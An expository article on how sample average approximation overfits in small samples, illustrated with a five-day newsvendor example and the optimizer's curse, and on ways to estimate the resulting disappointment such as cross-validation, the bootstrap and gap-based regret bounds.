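# Why optimising against an empirical distribution overfits in small samples, and how distributionally robust optimisation is meant to correct it

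## The decision problem and the data

Stochastic optimisation is the branch of applied mathematics that deals with choosing before the facts are in. A shop orders stock before it knows the day's demand, and an investor buys shares before knowing what they will return. Beale and Dantzig, working independently, gave such problems their standard form in 1955, as Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann recount in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024). Someone picks a decision $x$ from a set $X$ of allowed ones. An uncertain outcome $\xi$ then arrives, and the two together produce a cost $h(x, \xi)$. If $P$ is the probability distribution of the outcome, the task is to solve

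$$\min_{x \in X} \; \mathbb{E}_P[h(x,\xi)],$$

that is, to find the decision with the lowest cost on average over everything that might happen.

The decision-maker cannot observe the true distribution $P$, which generates both the past data and the future outcomes. They have only a list of $N$ past outcomes, which the theory usually assumes are independent draws from $P$. The obvious approach is to estimate a single distribution from the list and treat it as the truth. Data-driven distributionally robust optimisation is meant to correct this approach by guarding against a set of plausible distributions, called the ambiguity set.

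### Five days of demand

The standard small example is the newsvendor problem. A shop sells something perishable and orders once a day, before opening. Each unit of demand it cannot meet costs it 3, in lost profit and annoyed customers, and each unit left at closing costs it 1. The shop has records of five days, on which customers wanted 20, 30, 40, 50 and 110 units, and it must decide how much to order tomorrow.

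The empirical distribution gives each of the $N$ observations probability $1/N$ and gives everything else probability zero. For the shop this means a one-in-five chance of each of the five recorded demands, and no chance at all of 45 or 111. Sample average approximation (SAA) puts this distribution in the place of $P$ and picks the decision with the lowest average cost on the observations:

$$\min_{x \in X} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(x,\xi_i).$$

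Some authors call this procedure empirical optimisation, and machine learning researchers call it empirical risk minimisation. The costs of three possible orders on the five recorded days are as follows.

| Order | Demand 20 | Demand 30 | Demand 40 | Demand 50 | Demand 110 | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 210 | 54 |
| 50 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 180 | 48 |
| 110 | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 0 | 60 |

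SAA orders 50, because no other order has a lower average cost. Each unit added between 40 and 50 saves 3 on each of the two days with higher demand and costs 1 on each of the other three, a net saving of 3 over the five days. Past 50, an extra unit saves 3 on only one day and costs 1 on the other four, so the average cost starts to rise. The best order is the smallest that fully covers demand on at least 3/(3+1), or 75 per cent, of days. *How Big Should Your Data Really Be?* (Besbes and Mouchtaki, 2021) calls this share the critical quantile. In general, SAA orders the observation whose rank, counting from the smallest, is the critical quantile times $N$, rounded up. For the shop, 0.75 × 5 = 3.75, which rounds up to 4, and the fourth smallest demand is 50.

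The SAA order depends only on the ranking of the demands, while the average cost depends on their sizes. If the busiest day had brought 1,000 customers instead of 110, SAA would still order 50, but the average cost would rise from 48 to 582.

An order of 50 would have cost 240 over the five days, with 180 of that falling on one day. A decision-maker who wants to give such days more weight than a simple average does can judge a decision by its conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which is the average cost over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. For an order of 50, the CVaR is 180 for the worst 20 per cent (one day) and 105 for the worst 40 per cent (two days).

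### What a decision promises and what it costs

The figure of 48 is the promised cost, the optimal value that a method reports for its own decision. *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) uses "certificate" for a promised cost that serves as an upper bound. The out-of-sample cost is the expected cost of the chosen decision under the true distribution, which is what the shop will pay on average if it keeps ordering 50. Computing it requires knowing $P$.

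Disappointment is the out-of-sample cost minus the promised cost, and it is negative when the out-of-sample cost is the lower of the two. Regret, which part of the literature calls the optimality gap, is the chosen decision's expected cost under the true distribution minus that of the best decision, so it is never negative.

These two faults are different, and each can occur without the other. Suppose that demand is really 110 on 24 per cent of days and takes each of the other four values on 19 per cent. An order of 50 then covers demand on 76 per cent of days and is still the best order, so the regret is zero. But its out-of-sample cost is 54.6 a day, which is 6.6 more than the budgeted 48. Suppose instead that demands of 20, 30 and 40 occur on 28 per cent of days each, and demands of 50 and 110 on 8 per cent each. An order of 50 now costs 31.2 a day on average, far below the budgeted 48,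 but an order of 40 would cost 27.6. The regret is therefore 3.6 a day, which does not appear in the shop's accounts.

Disappointment and regret also have different remedies. Adding 20 to every promised cost lowers disappointment but leaves the order and the regret unchanged. This may still be worth doing for a business that has to set aside cash.

Published figures show the two faults changing separately. Homem-de-Mello and Bayraksan (2013), in *Monte Carlo Sampling-Based Methods for Stochastic Optimization*, simulated a newsvendor who buys at 5, sells at 6 and gets 1 back for each unsold unit. Demand is exponentially distributed with mean 10, so a formula gives the best order, 2.23, and its expected profit, 1.07. They ran SAA on samples of increasing size. The last three columns below come from evaluating their orders under the true distribution, using profits instead of costs and rounding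 at the end.

| Observations | SAA order | Promised profit | True expected profit | Disappointment | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.46 | 1.11 | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| 30 | 1.44 | 0.84 | 0.95 | −0.11 | 0.13 |
| 90 | 1.54 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 270 | 2.02 | 1.06 | 1.07 | −0.01 | 0.01 |

With 90 observations, the predicted profit almost exactly matched the realised profit, but the order was still 31 per cent too small. Comparing the two profits would therefore not have revealed the error. These figures come from a single run, and another would give different ones.

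Since the data are random, a method can also be judged over many hypothetical data sets. Its reliability is the probability that the promised cost is at least the out-of-sample cost. In *From Data to Decisions*, Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017) instead use the probability that the out-of-sample cost exceeds the promised cost. They call this out-of-sample disappointment, so a disappointment of 0.3 in their papers is a probability, not an amount of money. They focus on underestimates because these do more harm to someone minimising costs than overestimates of the same size. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Markovian Data* (2021) describes a low out-of-sample cost and a low frequency of disappointment as aims that "stand in direct competition with each other".

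### Why SAA comes first, and where it runs short of data

SAA requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution and has no settings to tune. Once the data are collected, the problem contains no randomness, and ordinary optimisation software can solve it. Under suitable conditions, its estimated cost and its decision approach the true optimum as $N$ grows.

*The Sample Average Approximation Method for Stochastic Discrete Optimization* starts from the law of large numbers, by which the average cost of any one decision approaches its expected cost as $N$ grows. If there are finitely many decisions, the largest error among them must also shrink to zero. Suppose the best decision has a lower expected cost than the runner-up by some gap. Once every error is smaller than half that gap, the best decision also has the lowest average cost on the data, so SAA picks it. The paper also shows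 that the probability of a wrong pick falls exponentially in $N$, so long as the costs do not have too heavy a tail.

With infinitely many decisions, such as every order size between 0 and 200, the proof requires uniform convergence, meaning that the largest error over all decisions goes to zero. Convergence at each decision separately is not enough because, however large $N$ is, some decision's average might still be badly off, and SAA might pick that decision. According to Homem-de-Mello and Bayraksan, uniform convergence holds when the cost is continuous and convex in the decision and the allowed decisions form a closed, bounded and convex set. The shop's problem meets these conditions if its order size is limited. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn point out that with heavy-tailed outcomes, the average cost of even a fixed decision may fail to converge, in which case the argument fails at its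 first step.

With plenty of data, the case for SAA is even stronger in newsvendor problems. In *Regret Optimality of Sample Average Approximation for Data-Driven Newsvendor Problems*, Lyu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) studied a seller who reorders every period using all past demand data. They proved that if the probability density of demand stays above some positive level near the best order quantity, the total regret of SAA over $T$ periods grows only like $\log T$, and that no other method using the same data can guarantee a better rate.

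These results do not establish how large $N$ has to be. Kleywegt and Shapiro construct a problem with three possible decisions and one rare event, whose probability can be set to 1 in 101. The first decision earns 1 in normal times and loses 200 if the event happens. The second neither earns nor loses. The third loses 2 in normal times and earns 100 if the event happens. On average the first and third each lose about 1, so the second is best. But a sample without the event makes the first decision look profitable, and a sample of 50 or fewer that contains it makes the third look profitable, because one gain of 100 outweighs 49 losses of 2. SAA therefore never chooses the second decision from a sample of 50 or fewer, although the convergence theorem applies in full.

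Kleywegt and Shapiro conceived SAA for problems where the distribution is known but the expected cost is too hard to calculate. A computer draws the sample, so the user can choose $N$ within the limits of computing time. If the answer looks doubtful, the user can draw a larger sample, or solve the problem several times on fresh samples and compare the candidate decisions on a bigger one. The shop can't do this, because it has to wait a day for a sixth observation. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn warn that SAA decisions tend to perform poorly when $N$ is small and further samples are costly.

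Small samples are also common in practice. Besbes and Mouchtaki note that a year of weekly sales gives only tens of observations, and using older data means assuming that demand has not changed since. For the newsvendor problem, they calculated SAA's exact worst-case regret for any $N$, averaging over data sets and then taking the worst case over all demand distributions. Where a shortage costs nine times as much as a surplus, this regret is 26.8 per cent of the best attainable cost with 20 observations and 8.1 per cent with 100. These figures are far below earlier bounds, but whether regret of this size is acceptable probably depends on the shop's margins.

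Their formula also covers the shop with five records and costs of 3 and 1. The worst-case regret is about 38 per cent, and it occurs when demand is zero on about 52 per cent of days and some fixed quantity on the rest. A sixth observation lowers the figure to about 24 per cent, but a seventh raises it to about 30 because of rounding. SAA orders the fourth-smallest of five demands, the fifth of six and the sixth of seven, so each new observation moves the order further above the 75 per cent target, until the eighth brings it back. Besbes and Mouchtaki found a rule that does better in the worst case by mixing two neighbouring observations. In the cases they report, it reaches the same regret with 17 to 40 per cent less data.

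Those figures concern regret. More data also makes disappointment smaller, but not necessarily less frequent. Van Parys and colleagues show with a simple example that, for a decision fixed in advance, the probability that the sample average understates the true expected cost tends to one half as $N$ grows. SAA instead uses the data to choose the decision with the lowest average cost, and reports that average.

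## Why the best decision on the data disappoints on new data

If the shop had settled on an order of 50 before looking at its records, the average of 48 would be a fair estimate of what that order costs. It might be too high or too low, but over many sets of five days the errors would cancel out. Instead, the shop compared all possible orders on the same five days and kept the one with the lowest average. An order can have a low average because it is a good order or because those five days happened to suit it, and picking the lowest average favours both. So the chosen order's average tends to be lower than its true expected cost, even though each order's average was a fair estimate on its own.

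### The central inequality

Decision $x$ has expected cost $f(x)$ under the true distribution and average cost $\hat f_N(x)$ on the $N$ observations. The best decision under the true distribution is $x^*$, with expected cost $v^* = f(x^*)$. SAA picks the decision $\hat x$ and estimates its cost as $\hat v_N = \hat f_N(\hat x)$.

Take any decision $x$ fixed in advance. Every observation comes from the true distribution, so each term $h(x,\xi_i)$ has expectation $f(x)$, and so does their average:

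$$\mathbb{E}[\hat f_N(x)] = f(x).$$

The expectation here is over all the data sets that could have been drawn. On any data set, SAA's estimated cost is the lowest average cost of any available decision, so it is at most the average cost of $x^*$ on the same data, or $\hat v_N \le \hat f_N(x^*)$. Taking expectations of both sides gives $\mathbb{E}[\hat v_N] \le f(x^*) = v^*$.

The other half needs no statistics. Regret is never negative, so $f(\hat x) \ge v^*$ on every data set. Together,

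$$\mathbb{E}[\hat v_N] \;\le\; v^* \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[f(\hat x)].$$

Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, explain the left-hand inequality by the order of minimisation and expectation. A minimum taken inside the expectation can use a different decision for each data set, while $v^*$ has to come from one decision for all of them. Mak, Morton and Wood (1999), in *Monte Carlo Bounding Techniques for Determining Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs*, compare this to having inside information, since SAA has to hedge only against the outcomes in the sample. Their proof allows non-convex or non-smooth costs, whole-number decisions and dependent observations, as long as the sample average for each fixed decision is unbiased. The two sides are equal only if $x^*$ is also a best decision on practically every data set.

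Subtracting the left end of the chain from the right end splits the expected disappointment into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(\hat x)] - \mathbb{E}[\hat v_N] = \big(v^* - \mathbb{E}[\hat v_N]\big) + \big(\mathbb{E}[f(\hat x)] - v^*\big).$$

The first bracket is the amount by which the promise falls below the best attainable cost on average, and the second is the expected regret. Neither can be negative, but the disappointment on a single data set can be, as it was in Homem-de-Mello and Bayraksan's run with 30 observations.

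The shop example shows how large the two parts can be. Suppose each of the five recorded demands has a true probability of one in five, so that 50 is the best order and its expected cost is 48 a day. Someone who doesn't know this records demand on five new days and uses SAA to choose an order. Averaged over all the samples they might get, SAA's estimate of the daily cost is 33.86, while the true expected cost of the chosen order is 54.54. The expected disappointment is therefore 20.68 a day, of which 6.54 is regret and the other 14.14 is the amount by which the estimate falls below 48, the lowest expected cost any order could achieve.

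### Guessing a number

The two halves have exact formulas when the decision $x$ is a guess at the outcome $\xi$ and the cost is the squared error, $(x-\xi)^2$. If the outcome has mean $\mu$ and variance $s$, a guess $x$ has expected cost $s + (x-\mu)^2$, so the best guess is $\mu$, with expected cost $s$.

SAA guesses the sample mean $\bar\xi$. Its promised cost satisfies the identity

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N(\xi_i-\bar\xi)^2 = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N(\xi_i-\mu)^2 - (\bar\xi-\mu)^2.$$

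The first term on the right has expectation $s$, and the second has expectation $s/N$, the variance of a mean of $N$ independent draws. The expected promised cost is therefore $s(1-1/N)$. The out-of-sample cost is $s + (\bar\xi-\mu)^2$, which has expectation $s(1+1/N)$.

With five observations, the SAA decision has an average in-sample cost of $0.8s$ and an average out-of-sample cost of $1.2s$, so the expected disappointment is $0.4s$. Half of this is regret, the extra cost of using the sample mean instead of $\mu$. The other half arises because the average in-sample cost is below the best attainable cost, $s$. The halves are equal because the same squared error $(\bar\xi-\mu)^2$ is subtracted from the in-sample cost and added to the out-of-sample cost.

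Statistics courses teach a partial correction, which is to divide the sum of squares by $N-1$ instead of $N$. With five observations, this raises the average estimate of the squared error from $0.8s$ to $s$. The corrected estimate is unbiased for the best possible guess, but the guess made from the data has an expected squared error of $1.2s$. Matching that would require multiplying the original estimate by 1.5. Neither correction changes the guess, so the regret stays at $0.2s$.

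### Smith and Winkler's three alternatives

The same effect appears whenever someone ranks noisy estimates and picks the best, even if the estimates are not sample averages. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies it for decision analysts, who estimate the value of several projects and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Because they are maximising value rather than minimising cost, the estimate for the chosen project tends to be too high instead of too low.

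In their simplest example, three alternatives all have a true value of zero. The analyst's estimates are independent and normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of one. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. The tables reproduced in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) give an average of 0.56 for two alternatives, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) quotes a textbook figure of about two for thirty alternatives. Regret is zero in all these cases because the alternatives are equally good.

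Smith and Winkler then moved the true values apart, to $-\Delta$, 0 and $\Delta$. A simulation error made the published disappointment figures for this case wrong. Smith and Winkler's correction (2007) shows that the disappointment fades much more slowly than the paper had suggested.

| Separation $\Delta$ | Disappointment as printed in 2006 | Corrected disappointment | Probability of choosing the best |
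|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

Even when the alternatives are one standard deviation apart and the analyst picks the right one nearly three times in four, the estimate for the chosen alternative is too high by about half a standard deviation on average.

These figures assume independent errors, but SAA's errors are far from independent. Smith and Winkler give an example with two equally good alternatives whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 per cent of the time, and the analyst picks it. If the errors always coincide, the chosen estimate is too high only half the time, and the bias disappears. SAA uses the same observations to evaluate every decision.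 An order of 51 costs almost the same as an order of 50 on each of the shop's five days, so a sample that makes one look too cheap does the same for the other. This is why the shop can compare hundreds of order sizes without the promised cost becoming absurdly low. The bias comes from errors in the estimated *differences* between decisions, so the number of decisions is a poor guide to its size.

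### The Bayesian remedy

Smith and Winkler propose to treat each estimate as evidence about a true value and not as the value itself. The analyst first states a prior distribution, which describes what the true values might be before the study. Bayes' rule then combines it with the estimates, and the analyst ranks the alternatives by the resulting posterior means. In the simplest case, the true values have a normal prior with mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$, and each estimate $V$ has an independent normal error with variance $\sigma^2$. The revised estimate is

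$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(V - m).$$

This pulls every estimate towards the prior mean, and pulls noisier estimates harder. If the noise variance equals the prior variance, an estimate 2 above the prior mean ends up 1 above it.

The remedy works because each revised estimate equals the alternative's expected true value given the original estimates. The analyst has only those estimates to go on, so the equality holds for whichever alternative they lead the analyst to choose, and choosing introduces no further bias. The original estimates, by contrast, are unbiased given the true values, which nobody knows when choosing.

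If all the estimates are equally noisy and share a prior, shrinking them leaves their order unchanged, so the analyst makes the same choice but expects less from it. If some estimates are noisier than others, shrinking can also change the choice. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post gives the example of ten boxes of coins. Nine have very unreliable labels, ranging from 36 to 60, and one has a reliable label of 50. The nine unreliably labelled boxes each hold 45 coins, so someone who picks the box with the highest label gets 45 coins instead of 50.

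Ben-Haim and several readers of Muehlhauser's post ask where the prior is supposed to come from. The guarantee holds only on average over true values drawn from the prior, so it can fail if the prior is wrong. If the three alternatives are all worth zero but the analyst's prior has mean zero and variance one, shrinkage halves the best estimate, which is still too high by about 0.43 on average. Ben-Haim prefers to do without a prior and choose the option that would still reach a required value if the estimates were as wrong as possible. Distributionally robust optimisation also replaces the prior with a worst case, but applies it to the distribution of outcomes rather than to a list of values.

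### More data raises the promise

On average, SAA's promised cost never falls as observations accumulate. Mak and colleagues prove this by leaving out one observation at a time. Take $N+1$ observations. For any decision, the average cost over all of them equals the average of the $N+1$ averages that each omit one observation. Finding a single decision that minimises the combined average can't give a lower value than minimising each of the smaller averages separately and then averaging the results. Each of those smaller problems is an ordinary SAA problem with $N$ observations, so

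$$\mathbb{E}[\hat v_{N+1}] \ge \mathbb{E}[\hat v_N].$$

With a single observation, the shop would order exactly what customers wanted that day and expect a cost of zero. The table shows what happens with larger samples, again assuming that the true distribution puts equal probability on the five recorded demands and that the best attainable cost is 48.

| Days of records | Average promised cost | Average out-of-sample cost |
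|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 64.00 |
| 2 | 16.00 | 57.60 |
| 3 | 26.40 | 56.22 |
| 4 | 33.86 | 56.13 |
| 5 | 33.86 | 54.54 |
| 6 | 35.15 | 54.14 |

The promised cost is the same with four days of data as with five. With these shortage and surplus costs, the best order for any five records is also a best order for any four of them, so re-optimising after dropping a record gains nothing.

The out-of-sample cost falls at every step here, but the theorem does not guarantee this. In Besbes and Mouchtaki's analysis, the worst-case regret rises when a seventh observation is added, so an extra observation can make the decision worse. According to *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023), the probability that SAA underestimates the cost of its decision does not vanish as $N$ grows, as is also true for a decision fixed in advance.

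### Why the shortfall shrinks like 1/N

In the squared-error case, disappointment was $2s/N$. Smooth problems in general follow the same pattern, and a second-order expansion shows why. Suppose the decision is a single number and $x^*$ is not at the edge of the allowed range. Let $g$ be the average slope of the cost at $x^*$ over the observations:

$$g = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N h'(x^*,\xi_i).$$

The true expected cost is flat at its minimum, so $g$ has expectation zero and differs from zero only by chance. Its variance is $G/N$, where $G$ is the variance of the slope for a single observation. Let $H$ be the curvature of $f$ at $x^*$, that is, its second derivative. Near $x^*$, the average cost on the data is then roughly

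$$\hat f_N(x) \approx \hat f_N(x^*) + g\,(x-x^*) + \tfrac12 H\,(x-x^*)^2.$$

(Strictly, the curvature should be that of the sample average, but the difference only affects terms smaller than $1/N$.) The lowest point of this curve is at $\hat x = x^* - g/H$. Putting that decision into the sample curve gives the promised cost, and putting it into the true curve gives the out-of-sample cost:

$$\hat v_N \approx \hat f_N(x^*) - \frac{g^2}{2H}, \qquad f(\hat x) \approx v^* + \frac{g^2}{2H}.$$

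Since $g^2$ has expectation $G/N$, the promise is on average about $G/(2HN)$ below the best attainable cost, and the average regret is about the same. The expected disappointment is the sum of these two gaps, about $G/(HN)$. For squared error, $G = 4s$ and $H = 2$, so the sum is $2s/N$, as before.

Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, prove a general version. For SAA without constraints and with several decision variables, $H$ becomes the matrix of second derivatives, $G$ the covariance matrix of the gradients, and the expected disappointment is

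$$\frac{1}{N}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(H^{-1}G\big)$$

plus terms that shrink faster than $1/N$. They use the formula to estimate the shortfall from the data. It also covers costs with kinks, such as the newsvendor's, provided that the *expected* cost is smooth.

The shop can therefore use it if demand varies continuously. At the best order, one more unit costs 1 on three-quarters of days and saves 3 on the rest, so $G = 3$. The curvature is 4 times the probability density of demand at that order. If the density there is 0.01 per unit, the expected disappointment is about 15 a day with five records and 0.75 with a hundred. The first figure is only a rough guide because five records is a small sample.

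### What makes the effect large

The number of observations appears in the denominator, and the noise in the costs appears in $G$. The trace adds up contributions from every direction in which the decision can move, so the number of decision variables also matters. The standard example is a linear prediction fitted by least squares, with $d$ coefficients and irreducible error of variance $\sigma^2$. The formula gives an average error of about $\sigma^2(1-d/N)$ on the sample and $\sigma^2(1+d/N)$ on new data. With 10 coefficients and 100 observations, these are $0.9\sigma^2$ and $1.1\sigma^2$. With 100 coefficients, the fit would normally pass through every observation and have zero error on the sample, and the expansion would be useless.

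According to Iyengar and colleagues, the bias is large when a single observation can shift the decision a long way, when the cost responds strongly to the shift, and when the shift tends to lower the cost of that same observation. Constraints reduce the bias because they stop the data from moving the decision in some directions.

Fitting a model first can also reduce the bias, but if the model is wrong, the decision can stay wrong however much data is collected. In one example, an investor chooses between two assets with correlated returns, but optimises under a fitted normal distribution that wrongly treats the returns as independent. The bias is smaller than with sample average approximation (SAA), because the observations influence the decision only through the fitted means. But even with unlimited data, the investor would choose holdings of 0.21 and 0.42, when the best are 0.04 and 0.41.

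A flat cost curve means a small $H$ and therefore a large bias, because many decisions cost almost the same and the sample can easily reorder them. When the ties are exact, $H$ is zero and the $1/N$ formula breaks down. *Assessing Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs via Sampling* (Bayraksan and Morton, 2009) gives an example in which the decision is a number $x$ between $-1$ and 1, the cost is $\xi x$, and $\xi$ is normal with mean zero and variance one. Every decision has an expected cost of zero. SAA chooses 1 if the sample mean is negative and $-1$ if it is positive, so its estimated cost is minus the absolute value of the sample mean. On average this is about $-0.8/\sqrt N$, or $-0.36$ with five observations. Halving the bias takes four times as much data, compared with twice as much in the smooth case. If $x$ could be any number, SAA would estimate an infinite gain however large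 the sample.

Regret is zero throughout this example, so a slow decline in the bias need not mean bad decisions, but it does matter for budgeting. Bayraksan and Morton consider problems with many optimal or nearly optimal solutions pervasive. *Bias Reduction in Sample-Based Optimization* (2021) also reports numerical experiments in which, in many cases of interest, the bias diminished slowly and could still be significant in large samples.

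SAA can badly underestimate costs when a sample misses a rare, costly event. In the shop example, the true distribution is still equal to the five records, so a busy day of 110 customers comes along one day in five. About a third of all five-day samples contain no such day. For these samples, SAA's estimated cost averages 11.17, but the orders it chooses actually cost 54.77 on average. For samples with at least one busy day, the estimate averages 44.91 and the actual cost 54.43. The actual costs are almost equal, so missing the busy day hardly affects the quality of the order in this problem. However, it makes the estimate far too low, and the third of samples without a busy day produces more than two-thirds of the expected disappointment. In Kleywegt and Shapiro's problem with three decisions, by contrast, a missing event also led SAA to a bad choice.

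When costs are heavy-tailed, the variance $G$ is large, and if it is infinite, the expansion no longer applies. A typical small sample also lacks the extreme outcomes that account for much of the true average cost.

### One effect under several names

In their 2024 survey, Kuhn and colleagues treat the optimizer's curse, error maximisation, optimisation bias and overfitting as different communities' names for one effect. The mechanism is the same, but the names imply that different things are at fault.

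The optimizer's curse and optimisation bias both concern the reported value. Specialists in stochastic optimisation usually use "optimisation bias" for the gap between the expected reported value and the true optimum, which leaves out the regret. Smith and Winkler compare the reported value with the true value of the chosen alternative, so their disappointment includes the regret. In the squared-error example, the expected disappointment is twice the optimisation bias.

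The criticism known as error maximisation concerns the decision itself. It comes from finance, where Markowitz's classical method chooses a portfolio by weighing its estimated return against its estimated variance. Michaud argued in 1989 that this method magnifies errors in the estimates. If an investor overestimates an asset's return, the optimiser buys a lot of that asset. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (2023) quotes Jorion as saying that optimisation "systematically overweights the assets with the highest estimation errors". The resulting portfolio has both an inflated estimated return and a poor mix of assets, and lowering the portfolio's estimated return afterwards would not improve the mix.

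In machine learning, "overfitting" refers to both faults. It can mean the gap between training loss and test loss, which correspond to the promised and out-of-sample costs. It can also mean that a model is so flexible that it predicts worse than a simpler one would, and so has higher regret. A large gap is poor evidence of the second fault, because a flexible model can have a larger gap than a simple one and still predict better.

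The winner's curse is older and comes from auctions. When several companies estimate the value of the same oil field, the one that overestimates it most is likely to win. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) recounts a 1969 sale of Alaskan oil leases in which the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. Selection favours overestimates, as it does in SAA, but here the estimates belong to rival bidders, who can protect themselves by bidding less. How much less to bid is a strategic question that the shop does not face. Econometricians have since used the name where there are no rivals, as Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019) do in *Inference on Winners* for the estimated effect of whichever policy did best in a randomised trial.

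How much this matters depends on what the estimate is for. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, considers a decision tree in which someone first learns which of several situations they are in and then picks the option with the higher estimated payoff. Picking that option is sensible, but averaging the winning estimates to value the whole tree gives a result that is systematically too high. Gelman therefore attributes the curse to the naive estimate, not to bad decisions by the optimiser. The squared-error example supports this up to a point. Half of the disappointment there comes from estimating the cost too low, but the other half is regret, which correcting the estimate alone would not remove.

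The optimistic figure can still cause a bad decision if someone compares it with an alternative. Suppose a supplier offers to run the shop's stock for a flat 50 a day. The offer looks poor against an estimated cost of 48, but if an order of 50 really costs 54.6 a day, as it did under one of the distributions considered earlier, the shop should accept. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, relies on such comparisons because it estimates the value of one step from the best-looking estimate at the next. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the problem maximisation bias and illustrates it with a game that starts with two actions. One ends the game with a reward of zero. The other leads to a choice among many further actions, each with an average reward of $-0.1$ and a standard deviation of one. After a few tries, some of these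 further actions will look better than zero by chance, and the program may then prefer the route that loses on average.

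## Estimating the shortfall before correcting it

The shop cannot compute its disappointment, but it can estimate it by evaluating an order on days whose data it did not use to choose that order. The usual procedures differ mainly in how they obtain those days.

### Holding days back

The simplest procedure uses a held-out set. The shop uses some of its days of data to choose an order, then averages that order's cost over the remaining days. Those days did not influence the choice, so the average is an unbiased estimate of that order's expected cost.

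With five days, both parts of the split are too small. If the shop chooses its order using three days and tests it on the other two, it can divide its records in ten ways. The estimate is 65 a day if the test days have demands of 40 and 50, and 120 if they have demands of 50 and 110. The procedure also tests the wrong kind of order. With three days, SAA orders the largest demand, because three-quarters of three is 2.25, which rounds up to 3. With all five, it orders the second largest.

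### Leaving out one day at a time

In k-fold cross-validation, the shop divides its records into k equal groups, leaves out each group in turn, chooses an order from the rest and tests it on the group left out. The estimate is the average of the k results. With five records, the shop would naturally leave out one day at a time.

| Demand left out | Order chosen from the other four | Promised cost | Cost on the day left out |
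|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 52.5 | 30 |
| 30 | 50 | 55 | 20 |
| 40 | 50 | 57.5 | 10 |
| 50 | 40 | 60 | 30 |
| 110 | 40 | 15 | 210 |
| Average | | 48 | 60 |

The estimated out-of-sample cost is 60 a day and the in-sample cost is 48, so the estimated disappointment is 12 a day. All of it comes from the last two rows, where leaving out the 50 or the 110 makes SAA order 40 instead of 50 and adds 30 to the cost of the omitted day.

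The estimate of 60 is very rough. If the five costs were independent, their average would have a standard error of about 38. The difference of 12 is less noisy, with a standard error of about 7, because the busy day raises both the promise and the estimate. The estimate of 60 also depends on how the shop breaks ties. With four records, every order between the third and the fourth smallest demand has the same average cost. The table uses the lowest of these orders, and using the highest would raise the estimate to 96.

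Even with more data, cross-validation estimates a method's average error over random training sets that are smaller than the full data set, as *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) explains. More data usually reduces the error, so the estimate tends to be too high. If the five recorded demands are equally likely, leaving out one day estimates the average cost with four days of records, which is 56.13, instead of the average cost with five, which is 54.54. This bias is usually minor. *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* (2023) reports a simulation with 90 observations, 10 of them held out at a time, in which the cross-validation estimates averaged 0.859 and the true errors 0.851. The paper calls this difference negligible compared with the variation of the estimate itself.

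The averaging over data sets matters more to someone who has only one. If the five demands are equally likely, an order of 50 costs exactly 48 a day and the shop will not be disappointed. Cross-validation still gives an estimate of 60, because it also tests the orders of 40 the shop would have placed with other records.

Error bars computed from the spread of the results tend to be too narrow, because each day appears in the training set of every other day and so the results are not independent. *Cross-validation* (2021) finds that the usual intervals are too narrow on average, and *Validating the Validation* (2019) finds the same in simulations with small samples, even when the data are well behaved.

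### Resampling the records

The bootstrap makes new data sets from the old one. The shop draws five days at random from its records, with replacement, so some days can appear more than once and others not at all. It uses this resample to choose how much to order, tests that order on the absent days, and repeats the process many times. A given day is absent from about 33 per cent of resamples when there are five records, and about 37 per cent when there are many.

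For the shop, the answer can be calculated exactly. In order of demand, the five days have average costs of 50.0, 40.5, 36.3, 47.1 and 205.1 over all the resamples that omit them, and the overall average is 75.8. This is well above the cross-validation figure of 60 because days repeat within a resample, so one that omits a particular day contains, on average, only about three of the other four.

The bootstrap's advantage is that it produces a range of disappointments. For each resample, the shop can compare the promised cost with the cost on the days left out of that resample. It can then find the smallest amount that, added to every promised cost, would have covered the actual cost in 90 per cent of resamples, and use that amount as a safety margin in its budget without changing its order.

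None of these three procedures can account for an event missing from the records. If the busy day had fallen outside the shop's five recorded days, it would have been missing from every training and test set.

### When fresh samples are cheap

Someone with a simulator can estimate the chosen decision's out-of-sample cost by averaging its cost over a large fresh sample. They can also bound the decision's regret, because Mak and colleagues proved that SAA's minimum in-sample cost is, on average, no higher than the best attainable cost.

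The user fixes a candidate decision $\hat x$ and draws $M$ fresh batches of $N$ outcomes. For each batch $m$, they solve the SAA problem and subtract its optimal value from the candidate's average cost on the same batch:

$$G_m = \hat f_N^{\,m}(\hat x) - \min_{x \in X} \hat f_N^{\,m}(x).$$

The average gap $\bar G$ estimates the candidate's regret, and on average it errs on the high side. With $s_G$ the standard deviation of the gaps and $t$ the appropriate value from Student's t-distribution, an approximate upper confidence bound on the regret is

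$$\bar G + t\,\frac{s_G}{\sqrt M}.$$

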